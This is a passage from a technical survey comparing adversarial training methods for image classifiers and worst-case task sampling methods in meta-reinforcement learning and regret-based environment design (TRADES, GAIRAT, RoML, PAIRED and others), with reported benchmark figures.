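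With 25,000 examples, the training data includes every step, and the adversarially trained model is close to the true staircase and more accurate than the ordinary one. Both training problems are convex, so the poor result with 40 examples is not due to failed optimization. If the true function is flat instead of a staircase, adversarial training helps at every sample size, because the robust solution is also the simplest.

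Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, find the same effect in linear regression. As in the earlier proof about reweighting, training from zero ends at a weighted sum of the training inputs. Suppose the true parameters are (1, 0, 1) and the only training input is (0, 0, 1), with target 1. Training ends at (0, 0, 1). If we add the input (1, 1, 0), whose correct target is also 1, training ends at (0.5, 0.5, 1). The added input moves the first parameter closer to its true value but makes the second one wrong.

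Whether the extra example helps depends on which inputs are common. Suppose the coordinates of new inputs are uncorrelated with mean zero, and the first has a variance of 1. If the second also has a variance of 1, the extra example lowers the expected squared error from 1 to 0.5. If the second has a variance of 10, the example raises the error from 1 to 2.75, even though its label is correct.

If this explanation is right, the drop in accuracy should shrink as the dataset grows. Raghunathan and colleagues trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 of different sizes and found that it did. They expect the drop to disappear with enough data, but this is an extrapolation, since it was still 7.9 points in the full comparison.

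Tsipras and colleagues observed the opposite trend. Adversarial training sometimes improved standard accuracy when data were scarce, especially on handwritten digits, and reduced it as the dataset grew. Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training also helped on the digits with larger datasets, though the improvement was smaller. They attribute the disagreement to a different random initialization that made their training work better. They also cite concurrent theoretical work in which the harm from training against a weak adversary first grows and then shrinks as data increase, while the harm from training against a strong one never disappears. Both trends could therefore be real, at different dataset sizes and attack strengths.

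### Robust self-training

If adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images because of a shortage of data, unlabeled images may help, since they are much cheaper to collect than labeled ones. Robust self-training first trains an ordinary model on the labeled images and uses it to label the others. It then trains a new model adversarially on both sets, while keeping its predictions on unaltered images close to the ordinary model's.

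Raghunathan and colleagues prove that this method removes the trade-off for linear regression without noise. With unlimited unlabeled data, the new model's standard error is no higher than the ordinary model's, and its robust error equals its standard error. They also tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabeled images. Accuracies are in percent.

| Method | Unlabeled images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
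|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| Adversarial training | No | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| Ordinary self-training | Yes | 96.4 | 0.3 |
| Robust self-training | Yes | 91.8 | 58.5 |

Robust self-training did better than adversarial training on both measures. It reduced the loss of standard accuracy from 7.9 to 3.4 points, but this loss is measured against an ordinary model trained without unlabeled images. Compared with ordinary self-training, which used the same images, the loss is 4.6 points. More data therefore removed a substantial part of the loss, but not all of it.

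The effect on standard accuracy also depends on what the adversary may change. In another test, the adversary could rotate images by up to 30 degrees and shift them by up to about a tenth of their size. Training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts raised robust accuracy from 0.2% to 73.9% and standard accuracy slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%. With robust self-training, robust accuracy was 75.1% and standard accuracy was 95.8%. Photographs vary naturally in angle and position, so learning to ignore these changes also helps with unaltered images.

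### Choosing the balance

Zhang, Xing and colleagues developed a method called TRADES that lets developers choose how much standard accuracy to give up. They divide a model's robust error into two parts. The first is the share of images it misclassifies without any attack. The second is the share it classifies correctly but so close to the decision boundary that a small alteration changes the answer. Their objective has a term for each part:

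loss on the original image + β × max over δ of the difference between the predictions for x and x + δ.

The first term uses the correct label. The second requires only that the prediction stay the same when an attacker alters the image, and a larger β gives this second term more weight. The following table shows CIFAR-10 accuracies in percent.

| β | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
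| 0.1 | 91.3 | 26.5 |
| 0.2 | 89.6 | 37.7 |
| 1 | 87.0 | 44.7 |
| 3 | 83.8 | 49.7 |
| 5 | 81.7 | 50.6 |

As β grows, each added point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of standard accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 11.2 points of robust accuracy and lowers standard accuracy by 1.8 points. Raising it from 3 to 5 adds only 1.0 point of robust accuracy and lowers standard accuracy by 2.1 points. The earlier model with one adjustable number had the same pattern. On handwritten digits, a much easier problem, standard accuracy fell by only about a quarter of a point over the whole range of β.

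TRADES can improve both standard and robust accuracy, rather than only trading one for the other. With a larger network and β = 1, it had 88.6% standard and 49.1% robust accuracy, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for standard adversarial training. In Raghunathan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, adding unlabeled images to TRADES through robust self-training raised standard accuracy from 84.0% to 89.7% and robust accuracy from 55.4% to 63.1%.

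Another option is to train against a milder adversary. "Friendly" adversarial training stops changing an image soon after the model misclassifies it, instead of continuing to raise the loss. In Zhang, Zhu and colleagues' tests, this raised standard accuracy from 86.9% to 89.2% and lowered robust accuracy only from 52.0% to 51.2%. The drop was much larger under a stronger attack with more steps and several random starts, where robust accuracy was 46.1%, compared with 51.3% for standard adversarial training.

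### Robust overfitting

Adversarially trained models classify altered training images much more accurately than altered test images. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, accuracy was about 93% on altered training images and 44% on altered test images.

Continuing adversarial training for too long can reduce robust accuracy. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues measured 52.0% robust accuracy at the best point during training but 46.7% at the end. Standard accuracy hardly changed, going from 86.9% to 86.6%, so a developer who watched only that figure would have missed the decline. Stopping early avoids much of the loss.

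Yang and colleagues also added dropout to TRADES at β = 3 on the house numbers, which raised standard accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Standard accuracy was 96.7% for ordinary training with dropout. On CIFAR-10, dropout improved both measures for TRADES but only standard accuracy for standard adversarial training. Part of the apparent trade-off therefore comes from how well these methods generalize, which developers can improve without changing the objective.

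### Adversarial images that raise ordinary accuracy

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, used altered images to improve standard accuracy rather than to defend against attacks. They trained EfficientNet networks, numbered B0 to B7 by size, on ImageNet. Training B3 only on altered images reduced its standard accuracy from 81.7% to 78.2%. Fine-tuning it on unaltered images then brought it within 0.2 points of ordinary training. After the same two steps, B7, the largest network, did slightly better than with ordinary training.

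They suspected that the harm came from batch normalization, which relies on the average and spread of the network's signals. Altered and unaltered images produce different signals, so shared averages fit neither. Their method, AdvProp, keeps separate batch normalization layers for the two kinds. One training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of unaltered images and create an altered version of each.
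2. Run the unaltered images through the network with the main normalization layers.
3. Run the altered images through the same network with the extra layers.
4. Add the two losses and update the parameters.

After training, they discard the extra layers, which add only about 0.5% to B7's parameters. AdvProp raised B7's accuracy from 84.5% to 85.2%. It improved every network they tried, by at most 0.4 points for those smaller than B4 and at least 0.6 for those larger than B4. The improvement was greater on difficult images. B7's accuracy rose by 7 points, to 44.7%, on 7,500 unmodified photographs chosen because classifiers tend to get them wrong.

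AdvProp resembles the earlier model with two settings because the network can partly separate its processing of altered and unaltered images. This is possible during training because it is known which images are altered. A defender facing a real attacker would not know this, so the result does not show that a model can resist attacks without losing standard accuracy.

AdvProp also needs much more computation than ordinary training. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that AdvProp's accuracy drops sharply when it is limited to the same training budget as ordinary training.

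### More weight on the most vulnerable images

Standard adversarial training looks for the worst version of each image but gives all images equal weight. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues argue that it should focus on the images that are easiest to attack, since these lie closest to the decision boundary. Their method, GAIRAT, counts the number of PGD steps κ that an image withstands before the model misclassifies it, up to a maximum K. The image's weight, before rescaling within the batch, is

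weight = [1 + tanh(λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K))] / 2,

where λ is a constant. With λ = 0 and K = 10, an image that the model misclassifies from the start has a weight of almost 1. An image that withstands five steps has a weight of 0.5, and one that withstands all ten has a weight of about 0.00005. GAIRAT therefore nearly ignores the images that are hardest to attack. It begins weighting only after an initial period of equal weights, because κ means little until the model has learned something.

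In the first results, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks rose from 52.0% to 57.8%, while standard accuracy fell by only 1.2 points.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Hitaj, Masi and colleagues, 2021) showed that much of this gain came from gradient masking. PGD finds a harmful alteration by following the gradient of the loss, so if the gradient is close to zero, it makes little progress even when a harmful alteration exists. Hitaj and colleagues multiplied the model's output scores by 10 before computing the loss for the attack, which restored a usable gradient without changing the model's answers. With this change, GAIRAT's robust accuracy at the end of training fell from 53.8% to 43.9%. Standard adversarial training had a robust accuracy of 46.7% under the original attack, which was the stronger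 of the two against it.

*Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (2023) repeated the comparison with AutoAttack, a combination of several strong attacks. It also tested MAIL, another method that gives vulnerable images more weight, and introduced its own method, VIR. In VIR, an image's weight depends on the model's confidence in the correct class and on how much an attack changes the model's prediction, and every image keeps a minimum weight. The figures are percent accuracy on CIFAR-10.

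| Method | Standard | Robust, PGD | Robust, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 86.2 | 54.5 | 51.9 |
| With GAIRAT | 85.2 | 57.1 | 42.3 |
| With MAIL | 84.8 | 58.9 | 47.1 |
| With VIR | 87.1 | 59.8 | 51.9 |
| TRADES | 85.2 | 54.8 | 53.1 |
| TRADES with VIR | 85.0 | 57.6 | 54.6 |

All three weightings improved the results against PGD, the kind of attack used in training. Against AutoAttack, GAIRAT was 9.6 points worse than equal weights and MAIL was 4.8 points worse. VIR made no difference to standard adversarial training and added 1.5 points to TRADES.

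An attack without access to the model's gradients gives further evidence of gradient masking. It reduced GAIRAT's accuracy to 52.0%, while PGD, which has full access to the model, reduced it only to 57.1%. Against a model trained with equal weights, the same attack was weaker than PGD, as expected.

Training can put extra weight on vulnerable images without causing this problem. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) also found signs of gradient masking in GAIRAT. Its own method penalizes less robust images more strongly, much as VIR does when combined with TRADES, and the trained models' robustness remained stable across the attacks in AutoAttack. Both methods leave the ordinary loss on the correct label unweighted, so no image loses nearly all its influence on training.

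Zhang, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that GAIRAT protects better against some attacks than others. The worst case in training is only the worst input that a particular search can find, so a model can get better at resisting the attacks found by that search while becoming more vulnerable to others.

### Unequal protection across classes

An average over images can also hide large differences between classes. *Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Sow, Lin and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier measurements on CIFAR-10 in which robust accuracy averaged about 49% but was only 14% for the weakest class. The differences between classes are much smaller with ordinary training. If some classes are rare in the training data, robust accuracy on the weakest can fall to zero. An attacker who can choose which images to alter will choose the most vulnerable ones, so the average overstates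 the protection.

Sow and colleagues address this by applying DRO across images as well as searching for the worst alteration of each. If ℓᵢ is the loss on the altered version of image i, its weight is

wᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ/r) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ/r).

A large r makes the weights nearly equal, while an r close to zero puts nearly all the weight on the image with the highest loss. With r = 1, an image with a loss of 2.5 counts about 7.4 times as much as one with a loss of 0.5, and with r = 2 it counts about 2.7 times as much. Sow and colleagues avoid very small values of r because putting all the weight on one image makes training unstable and usually hurts generalization.

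One method reportedly raised overall robust accuracy against PGD on CIFAR-10 by 3.5 points, mostly because of better results on vulnerable images. But GAIRAT also improved accuracy against PGD, so this gain alone does not show that the model resists stronger attacks.

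## Simulated agents trained on their lowest-return tasks

A simulated agent generates its own training data, so developers can choose which tasks it trains on instead of reweighting a fixed dataset. In this section, a task is a simulated environment, such as one where a robot has a particular body mass, and it is hard if the current agent earns a low return there. Most experiments use meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL), which trains an agent on many tasks so that it adapts quickly to a new one. Training more on low-return tasks usually raised the lowest returns and often lowered the mean return slightly, though some simple versions lowered both.

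### Why average training can leave some tasks with poor returns

A meta-RL agent isn't told which task it faces. It starts with a general policy and adapts it based on the results of its actions. Standard training samples tasks at random and maximizes the average return, so rare tasks have little influence.

In *Robust Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum-Based Task Sampling*, Matsumoto, Matsuba and Kujirai (2022) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run at a target speed between 0 and 3, where higher speeds are harder. They used model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which trains initial parameters so that a few ordinary training steps can adapt them to any task. After 1,000 epochs, the robot had its highest score, 87, at a speed of 0.65, and its scores were negative at speeds of 2.5 and above.

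### Task-Robust MAML

Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020), in *Task-Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, apply minimax training to MAML. If fᵢ(w) is the loss on task i with initial parameters w, the loss after one adaptation step of size a is

Fᵢ(w) = fᵢ(w − a∇fᵢ(w)).

The adaptation step uses a few examples from the task, and the resulting loss is measured on separate examples. MAML minimizes the average of Fᵢ over tasks, while Task-Robust MAML minimizes the largest Fᵢ. Task-Robust MAML gives each task a weight and, after each step, raises the weights of the sampled tasks in proportion to their losses. It then adjusts the weights so that none is negative and they sum to 1. Group DRO works similarly but multiplies the weights instead of adding to them.

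Collins and colleagues tested Task-Robust MAML on supervised tasks, including fitting a sine curve from ten points. They trained the model on 95 tasks with low amplitudes and only five with amplitudes near the maximum, then tested it on 490 tasks across the whole range, 390 of them at amplitudes missing from training. The method lowered the worst task's squared error from 2.57 to 1.68 but raised the average from 0.66 to 0.77.

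In another test, each task was an alphabet, and the model had to tell 20 of its characters apart after seeing one example of each. MAML sampled alphabets in proportion to the number of different 20-character problems they contain, so an alphabet with 40 characters would be sampled about 2.6 million times as often as one with 25. Task-Robust MAML raised the lowest accuracy on any training alphabet from 33.9% to 82.4%. Average accuracy on the training alphabets fell from 99.2% to 92.2% when they were weighted as in MAML's training, but rose from 76.5% to 90.0% when they were weighted equally. Part of this improvement may come from sampling the alphabets equally often rather than from minimizing the largest loss.

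### Training on the worst share of tasks

Minimax training can give too much influence to a single task that rarely occurs. Wang, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple Yet Effective Strategy to Robustify the Meta Learning Paradigm*, therefore minimize CVaR, the average loss over the worst share α of tasks. In each training step, their method, DR-MAML, estimates the loss threshold for that share from a batch of tasks, then updates the model using only the tasks with losses above the threshold.

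They used α = 0.3 for the sine curves and α = 0.5 for the images. The table below shows squared error on the sine-curve test tasks and percent accuracy on the image test tasks. Mini-ImageNet is a collection of photographs, and each of its tasks has five classes with one example per class.

| Test | Measure | MAML | Task-Robust MAML | DR-MAML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine curves (error) | Average | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
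| Sine curves (error) | Worst task | 2.57 | 1.68 | 1.70 |
| New alphabets | Average | 67.6 | 74.3 | 74.6 |
| New alphabets | Worst task | 49.7 | 58.4 | 51.0 |
| Mini-ImageNet, new tasks | Average | 46.6 | 48.5 | 49.4 |
| Mini-ImageNet, new tasks | Worst task | 44.7 | 45.9 | 47.1 |

DR-MAML improved both measures in all three tests, although on the alphabets it improved the worst task much less than minimax training did. The averages could improve despite the usual trade-off because the test tasks differed from the training tasks. In the sine test, 95% of the training tasks were easy, while most of the test tasks had larger amplitudes. Giving the hard training tasks more weight therefore made the training mix more like the test mix.

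Wang and colleagues also tried group DRO's exponential weights in place of the fixed cutoff. On the sine curves, this gave an average error of 0.61 and a worst error of 1.90, both higher than with the cutoff. On new mini-ImageNet tasks, the two versions differed by at most half a point.

### Why a critic can bias CVaR training

CVaR is harder to optimize in reinforcement learning, where the agent's policy affects how often bad results occur. A policy gradient method makes the actions in good attempts more likely and those in bad attempts less likely. For average return, its update is

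average over attempts of (R − b) g,

where R is the attempt's return, g is the parameter change that most increases the probability of its actions, and b is a baseline. Usually b comes from a critic, a second network that predicts the return. A good baseline makes the updates less noisy. It does not change the average update, because the probabilities of all possible attempts sum to 1, so g averages to zero.

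In ordinary reinforcement learning with a single task, CVaR covers the worst share α of attempts. The update averages (R − b)g over these attempts only, and g no longer averages to zero. If q is the return at the edge of the worst share, then a baseline b adds an error of

((q − b)/α) × the gradient of the probability that R ≤ q, with q held fixed.

The error disappears only if b = q. Suppose q = 0, an attempt has a return of −2, and the critic predicted −6. The update makes this bad attempt more likely because it went better than predicted. In average-return training, updates from the good attempts would outweigh this one, but CVaR training discards those attempts. Greenberg and colleagues note that the bias can reverse the direction of the update. Developers of CVaR methods have therefore had to accept biased updates or train without a critic, which makes the updates noisier.

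Greenberg and colleagues prove that this bias vanishes in meta-RL when the worst share is taken over tasks instead of attempts. The agent's policy cannot change how often each task occurs. Training also keeps every attempt at a hard task, including the successful ones, so within each task the probabilities still sum to 1 and the baseline cancels. The gradient of CVaR is then the average of the ordinary policy gradients on the hard tasks.

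Tasks enter and leave the worst share as the policy changes. This has no first-order effect on CVaR, because these tasks all have an average return of q and the total probability of the worst share stays at α. The proof assumes that returns have a continuous distribution and that the agent's average return varies continuously across tasks.

### CVaR-ML and RoML

The proof leads to a simple method, CVaR-ML, which works with any meta-RL algorithm:

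1. Sample a batch of N tasks.
2. Run the agent on each task one or more times and compute its average return there.
3. Find the return at the edge of the worst share α of the batch.
4. Give the meta-RL algorithm only the data from tasks at or below that return.

With α = 0.05, CVaR-ML learns from only five tasks in a batch of 100. Suppose task i would contribute gᵢ to the gradient. CVaR-ML changes this contribution to gᵢ/α if the task is in the worst fraction α of tasks, which happens with probability α, and to zero otherwise. Compared with drawing every task from the worst fraction, this gives the same average contribution, but the average squared contribution is 1/α times as large. Sampling only from the worst fraction therefore reduces the variance of the gradient by a factor of at least 1/α, which is 20 here.

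RoML (Robust Meta RL) approximates such sampling. It uses an adjustable distribution over tasks, with parameters φ, which starts out equal to the original distribution. One training step works as follows:

1. Draw most of the batch from the adjustable distribution and, optionally, the rest from the original one.
2. Run the agent on these tasks and train it on all of them.
3. Weight each task by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the distribution that produced it. Use these weights to estimate q, the return at the edge of the original worst share α.
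4. Select the tasks with returns at or below q, or the worst fifth of the batch if that includes more tasks.
5. Change φ to make tasks like the selected ones more likely, using the weights from step 3.

Steps 3 to 5 are a version of the cross-entropy method, a technique for sampling rare events. Each batch starts from the hard part of the previous one, so sampling can reach the original worst 5% in a few rounds. In principle, the worst fifth of the worst fifth is only 4% of all tasks. Once more than a fifth of a batch falls below q, the method selects all of those tasks, so it does not keep narrowing toward the single worst one.

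RoML requires control over the training tasks and a known distribution over them. Greenberg and colleagues mostly described tasks by numbers such as body mass and used distributions with a single peak. If the hard tasks form two separate clusters, a single-peaked distribution cannot concentrate on both. It is also unclear how to apply RoML to tasks with no natural ordering, such as different sets of image classes.

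### Crossing a bridge in the rain

Greenberg and colleagues first tested both methods in a simulated world called Khazad Dum. The agent must reach a goal quickly, by a short path over an exposed bridge or a longer, safe path. Rain damages the agent directly and also makes the bridge slippery, so the agent may fall into an abyss. Each task has a different amount of rain, usually little but occasionally a lot. The agent attempts each task four times. The experiment used a target level of α = 0.01.

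Training for average return with VariBAD, a standard meta-RL algorithm, produced an agent that took the short path and occasionally fell. CVaR-ML and RoML both produced agents that took the longer path, which was slower but gave higher returns in the worst 1% of tasks. RoML learned much faster than CVaR-ML, as expected from the variance argument, and its average return was competitive with VariBAD's.

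The agent cannot see how much rain there is and is affected by it only on the bridge, so on its first attempt it must choose the same path whatever the weather, much like the earlier model with a single adjustable number.

RoML's oversampling was temporary in this experiment. Once the agent had learned to take the longer path, the rain no longer affected its return, and the sampling distribution gradually went back to the original.

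### Running and walking robots

Greenberg and colleagues then used three simulated robots: a running cheetah, a humanoid and a four-legged "ant". The tasks differed in target speed or location, body mass, or a combination of mass, head size and damping (resistance to movement). Three more sets of cheetah tasks each varied ten randomly chosen physical properties. The researchers added RoML to VariBAD in all 12 sets of tasks and to PEARL, another meta-RL algorithm, in the six sets with the cheetah.

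The next table gives the return without RoML, then with it, for the worst 5% of 1,000 test tasks and for all 1,000. Each figure is an average over 30 training runs.

| Environment | VariBAD, worst 5% | VariBAD, mean | PEARL, worst 5% | PEARL, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, speed | −202 → −184 | −82 → −95 | −1156 → −1089 | −534 → −519 |
| Cheetah, mass | 1072 → 1259 | 1558 → 1581 | 1115 → 1186 | 1726 → 1553 |
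| Cheetah, body | 835 → 935 | 1616 → 1582 | 800 → 808 | 1655 → 1437 |
| Cheetah, ten properties (a) | 1126 → 1227 | 1893 → 1819 | 1140 → 1141 | 1843 → 1783 |
| Cheetah, ten properties (b) | 1536 → 1697 | 1984 → 1950 | 1623 → 1657 | 1866 → 1859 |
| Cheetah, ten properties (c) | 988 → 999 | 1617 → 1616 | 1016 → 1024 | 1425 → 1399 |
| Humanoid, speed | 801 → 833 | 880 → 883 | | |
| Humanoid, mass | 1283 → 1378 | 1645 → 1580 | | |
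| Humanoid, body | 1290 → 1365 | 1678 → 1618 | | |
| Ant, location | −500 → −454 | −229 → −224 | | |
| Ant, mass | 1370 → 1385 | 1473 → 1475 | | |
| Ant, body | 1365 → 1368 | 1476 → 1472 | | |

RoML raised returns on the worst 5% of tasks in all 18 comparisons, but raised the mean return in only five. In ten of the other 13, the mean fell by 4% or less. With PEARL, it fell by 10% on cheetahs with varying mass and by 13% on cheetahs with varying bodies. With VariBAD on the cheetah speed tasks, where all returns are negative, the mean became 16% more negative.

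The trade-off between return on the worst 5% of tasks and mean return was sometimes good and sometimes poor. With VariBAD on cheetah mass, the worst 5% gained 187 points and the mean did not fall. With PEARL on cheetah body, the worst 5% gained only 8 points while the mean fell by 218. The smallest gain in the worst 5%, from 1140 to 1141, is far smaller than the variation between runs.

RoML's humanoids showed one way to handle a hard task. With a heavy body, they leaned forward so that gravity pulled them along.

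CVaR-ML failed to learn in all the cheetah environments, even after many training steps. When the cheetah's mass varied, CVaR-ML's mean return was 113, compared with 1558 for VariBAD, and its worst 5% of returns averaged 38. The same objective therefore had opposite effects depending on how the researchers sampled tasks. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that CVaR-ML had too little data in each training step. Noisy task selection may also have contributed, because the experiments estimated each task's return from a single run. An unlucky run could make an easy task count as hard, and the proof of unbiased gradients does not cover this case.

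Repeating a few hard tasks did not work either. In another test, Greenberg and colleagues sampled 100 tasks at the start, kept the five with the lowest returns and trained only on those. The agent's return on the worst 5% of tasks was about the same as VariBAD's in one environment (839 to 835) and lower in the other three. In one of those three, it was 1340, compared with 1536 for VariBAD and 1697 for RoML. The five tasks were hard for an untrained agent, but they may not have stayed the hardest, and they covered little of the range of tasks.

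### Starting with tasks the agent can learn

A low return may also mean that a task is still too difficult to teach the agent anything, so Matsumoto and colleagues limited which hard tasks the running robot trained on. Their method divides the target speeds into easy, middle and difficult regions. For the first half of training, it draws half of the tasks from the easy region and half from the middle one. It then moves the boundaries toward higher speeds in ten steps until these two regions cover the full range. Within each region, it favors low-scoring tasks, but a tenth of the sampling in the easy region stays random so that the robot does not forget easy tasks.

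Both parts of the method were necessary. Limiting the region without favoring low-scoring tasks gave about the same results as MAML. Favoring low-scoring tasks across the full range gave lower scores than the combined method at most speeds.

After 1,000 epochs, the combined method had almost the same mean score as MAML over the training speeds (44.1 compared with 44.5), with less than a third of the variance. At the top training speed of 3, it scored 3, compared with about −28 for MAML, but its highest score at any speed was 72, compared with 87 for MAML. It also did better than MAML at speeds above 3 and up to 5, which were not included in training.

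The cheetah showed a similar pattern, but its scores on some easy tasks fell further. Its score at speed 3 rose from about −28 to 28, while its score for standing still fell from about 49 to 13. The mean over the training speeds fell from 45.5 to 42.7.

### An adversary that must keep the original tasks

Another way to prevent too narrow a focus is to penalize the sampler for moving far from the original distribution. Wang, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fast Adaptation from Adversarially Explicit Task Distribution Generation*, train a network that turns the original task distribution p₀ into a harder one, p. This adversary maximizes

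average loss under p − λ × average under p₀ of ln(p₀(task)/p(task)),

while the model minimizes its average loss under p. If p gives an original task almost no probability, the logarithm becomes very large. The adversary can therefore make an easy task rare but cannot remove it, whereas CVaR gives easy tasks a weight of zero.

Without the penalty (λ = 0), the adversary in the sine-curve test concentrated on a narrow part of the task range, and the model then failed badly on the original distribution. With the penalty, the adversary favored large amplitudes, and the method, AR-MAML, had an average error of 0.459 on the original distribution, compared with 0.499 for MAML. On the worst half of those tasks, error fell from 0.858 to 0.782.

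On the adversary's distribution, the average error fell further, from 0.508 to 0.405. But AR-MAML trained on that distribution, so the original distribution gives a fairer comparison. Wang and colleagues report similar advantages for two simulated robots that had to reach different locations. In one test with pendulums, however, DR-MAML had a slightly lower average error than AR-MAML on the original tasks.

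### Predicting which tasks will be hard

Finding the hardest tasks by running the agent on all of them is expensive. Model predictive task sampling (MPTS), which Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation*, predicts the difficulty instead. A small network learns from past results to estimate the loss on a task from its description, such as a robot's mass. MPTS applies this network to a large pool of candidate tasks and trains the agent on those with the highest value of

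score = γ₀ × predicted loss + γ₁ × uncertainty of the prediction.

The second term also selects tasks for which the network's predictions are uncertain, so training does not keep returning to the same hard tasks. In the sine-curve test, the correlation between predicted and actual losses was between 0.4 and 0.8. It declined during training, which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to later batches containing less varied tasks.

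On every meta-RL benchmark, MPTS with MAML raised returns in the worst 10% of tasks by over 20% compared with average training. It took about as long as average training, while a CVaR method that ran twice as many tasks and kept the harder half took 35% longer in one environment.

Wang and colleagues also compared MPTS with RoML, using PEARL and the cheetah with varying mass. MPTS raised return on the worst 5% of tasks by over 9% relative to average training, and its mean return was about 10% higher than RoML's. Doing better on the hardest tasks in that environment therefore did not require RoML's loss of average return.

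Results for image classification were more consistently positive. Wang and colleagues adapted CLIP, a model that links images with text, to tasks from six datasets. MPTS raised accuracy by 0.5 to 2.3 points on the worst 10% of tasks and by 0.4 to 1.7 points on average. Wang and colleagues contrast this with meta-RL, where methods often improve worst-case performance but lower the average.

The choice of hard tasks mattered most in a simulation of landing a spacecraft with varying engine strength. The CVaR method and group DRO both had low average returns and the lowest returns on the worst 10% of tasks. Wang and colleagues explain that selecting or reweighting tasks by difficulty alone tends to fail when it often picks unsolvable ones. MPTS did better on the worst tasks than training for average return did, because it also sampled uncertain tasks. It too favored weak engines, but it still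 explored the whole range early in training.

A larger pool of candidates lets MPTS find harder tasks but can also make the selection too narrow. On the sine curves, pools two or four times the batch size improved the results, but a pool eight times the batch size made them worse. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Robust*, found the same problem and added a bonus for choosing tasks that differ from one another. Their method could then choose from pools 64 times the batch size, which amounts to training on roughly the hardest 1.6% of candidates. They report that it was more robust than earlier methods, including MPTS, and sometimes learned faster.

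## Simulated agents trained where their regret is highest

Training on low-return tasks can waste effort on some that no agent could do well, as happened with the weakest engines in the spacecraft simulation. Choosing tasks by regret avoids this in principle, because an impossible task has zero regret. In this section, a task is one configuration of a simulated environment, such as a particular maze, and it is hard if the agent's estimated regret on it is high. Regret-based training has helped agents solve difficult mazes and pursue the intended goal in rare situations. But it can distort behavior when the agent cannot tell which task it faces, and common estimates of regret are often poor.

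### Why regret excludes impossible tasks

Suppose an agent earns 1 for solving a maze and 0 for failing. It solves the first maze 90% of the time and the second 20% of the time, though a better agent would always solve both. No agent can solve the third maze, because walls surround the goal. An adversary that minimizes the agent's return picks the third maze. Regret is the gap between the best possible average return and the agent's own, which is 0.1, 0.8 and 0 for the three mazes, so an adversary that maximizes regret picks the second.

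An impossible maze also makes the lowest return useless for comparing agents, because every agent's lowest return is 0 whether it solves all the other mazes or none of them. Dennis and colleagues prove that minimizing the largest regret avoids this problem under two conditions. First, some policy must succeed on every solvable task. Second, the gap in return between the worst success and the best failure must be larger than the variation among successes and the variation among failures. Failing on a solvable task then causes a regret at least as large as that gap, while a policy that succeeds wherever possible always has a smaller regret. The policy with the smallest maximum regret therefore solves every solvable task.

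They call their two-agent method for estimating regret PAIRED. One training step works as follows:

1. The adversary builds a maze by placing the start, the goal and the walls.
2. Both agents attempt the maze several times.
3. The method estimates regret as the second agent's best return minus the first agent's average return.
4. It trains the first agent to lower this number, and the second agent and the adversary to raise it.

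Agents earn more reward for solving a maze faster, so the adversary does best by building the easiest maze that the second agent can solve and the first cannot. As the first agent improves, the adversary has to build harder mazes.

Dennis and colleagues tested the agents on difficult, human-designed mazes that were not used in training. In one, PAIRED agents succeeded in 40% of attempts, compared with 10% for agents trained against a return-minimizing adversary and 0% for agents trained on random mazes. In another, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of attempts and the others never did. The researchers also trained a simulated hopping robot while an adversary applied forces to its joints. Once the return-minimizing adversary could use its full strength, it drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training, while the PAIRED adversary kept the task feasible.

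However, the second agent is an imperfect reference. Jiang (2023) found in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* that, in simulated car racing, PAIRED often produced simple tracks that happened to favor the second agent.

Prioritized level replay (PLR) draws random tasks, estimates the agent's regret on each, and stores those with the highest estimates for later training. It needs no second agent or trained adversary. In most of the experiments below, the agent trains only on stored tasks, and PLR uses new ones only to estimate regret. A related method, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to stored tasks and keeps the variants with high regret.

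### Ice that the driver cannot see

Even if every training task is solvable, changing how often each one occurs can teach the agent the wrong habits. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) call this change in training conditions curriculum-induced covariate shift in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*. In their example, a self-driving car trains on many icy roads to learn to handle ice. If ice is hard to see in advance, the car may learn to drive slowly everywhere.

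Suppose an agent must choose how fast to drive without knowing whether the road is icy. Driving slowly always earns 5, while driving fast earns 10 on a dry road and −40 on ice.

| Share of icy roads | Average return, slow | Average return, fast |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (real use) | 5 | 7.5 |
| 10% | 5 | 5 |
| 30% (training) | 5 | −5 |

With 30% ice in training, the agent learns to drive slowly on every road. In real use it then earns 5 instead of 7.5, a loss of one third. Driving slowly becomes the best choice in training once more than 10% of the roads are icy, so even modest oversampling can distort the agent's behavior.

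Minimizing the largest regret does not remove the problem. Driving fast on ice has a regret of 45, because driving slowly would have earned 5 instead of −40. Driving slowly on a dry road has a regret of 5. The agent minimizes its largest expected regret by choosing its speed at random and driving fast 10% of the time, which gives an expected regret of 4.5 on both kinds of road. This policy earns only 5.25 on average in real use.

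If the agent can see the ice, it can drive fast on dry roads and slowly on icy ones. This policy is best with either 5% or 30% ice, so training on extra ice no longer changes what the agent should learn. An agent that can't see the ice corresponds to the earlier model with one adjustable setting, and an agent that can see it corresponds to the model with two.

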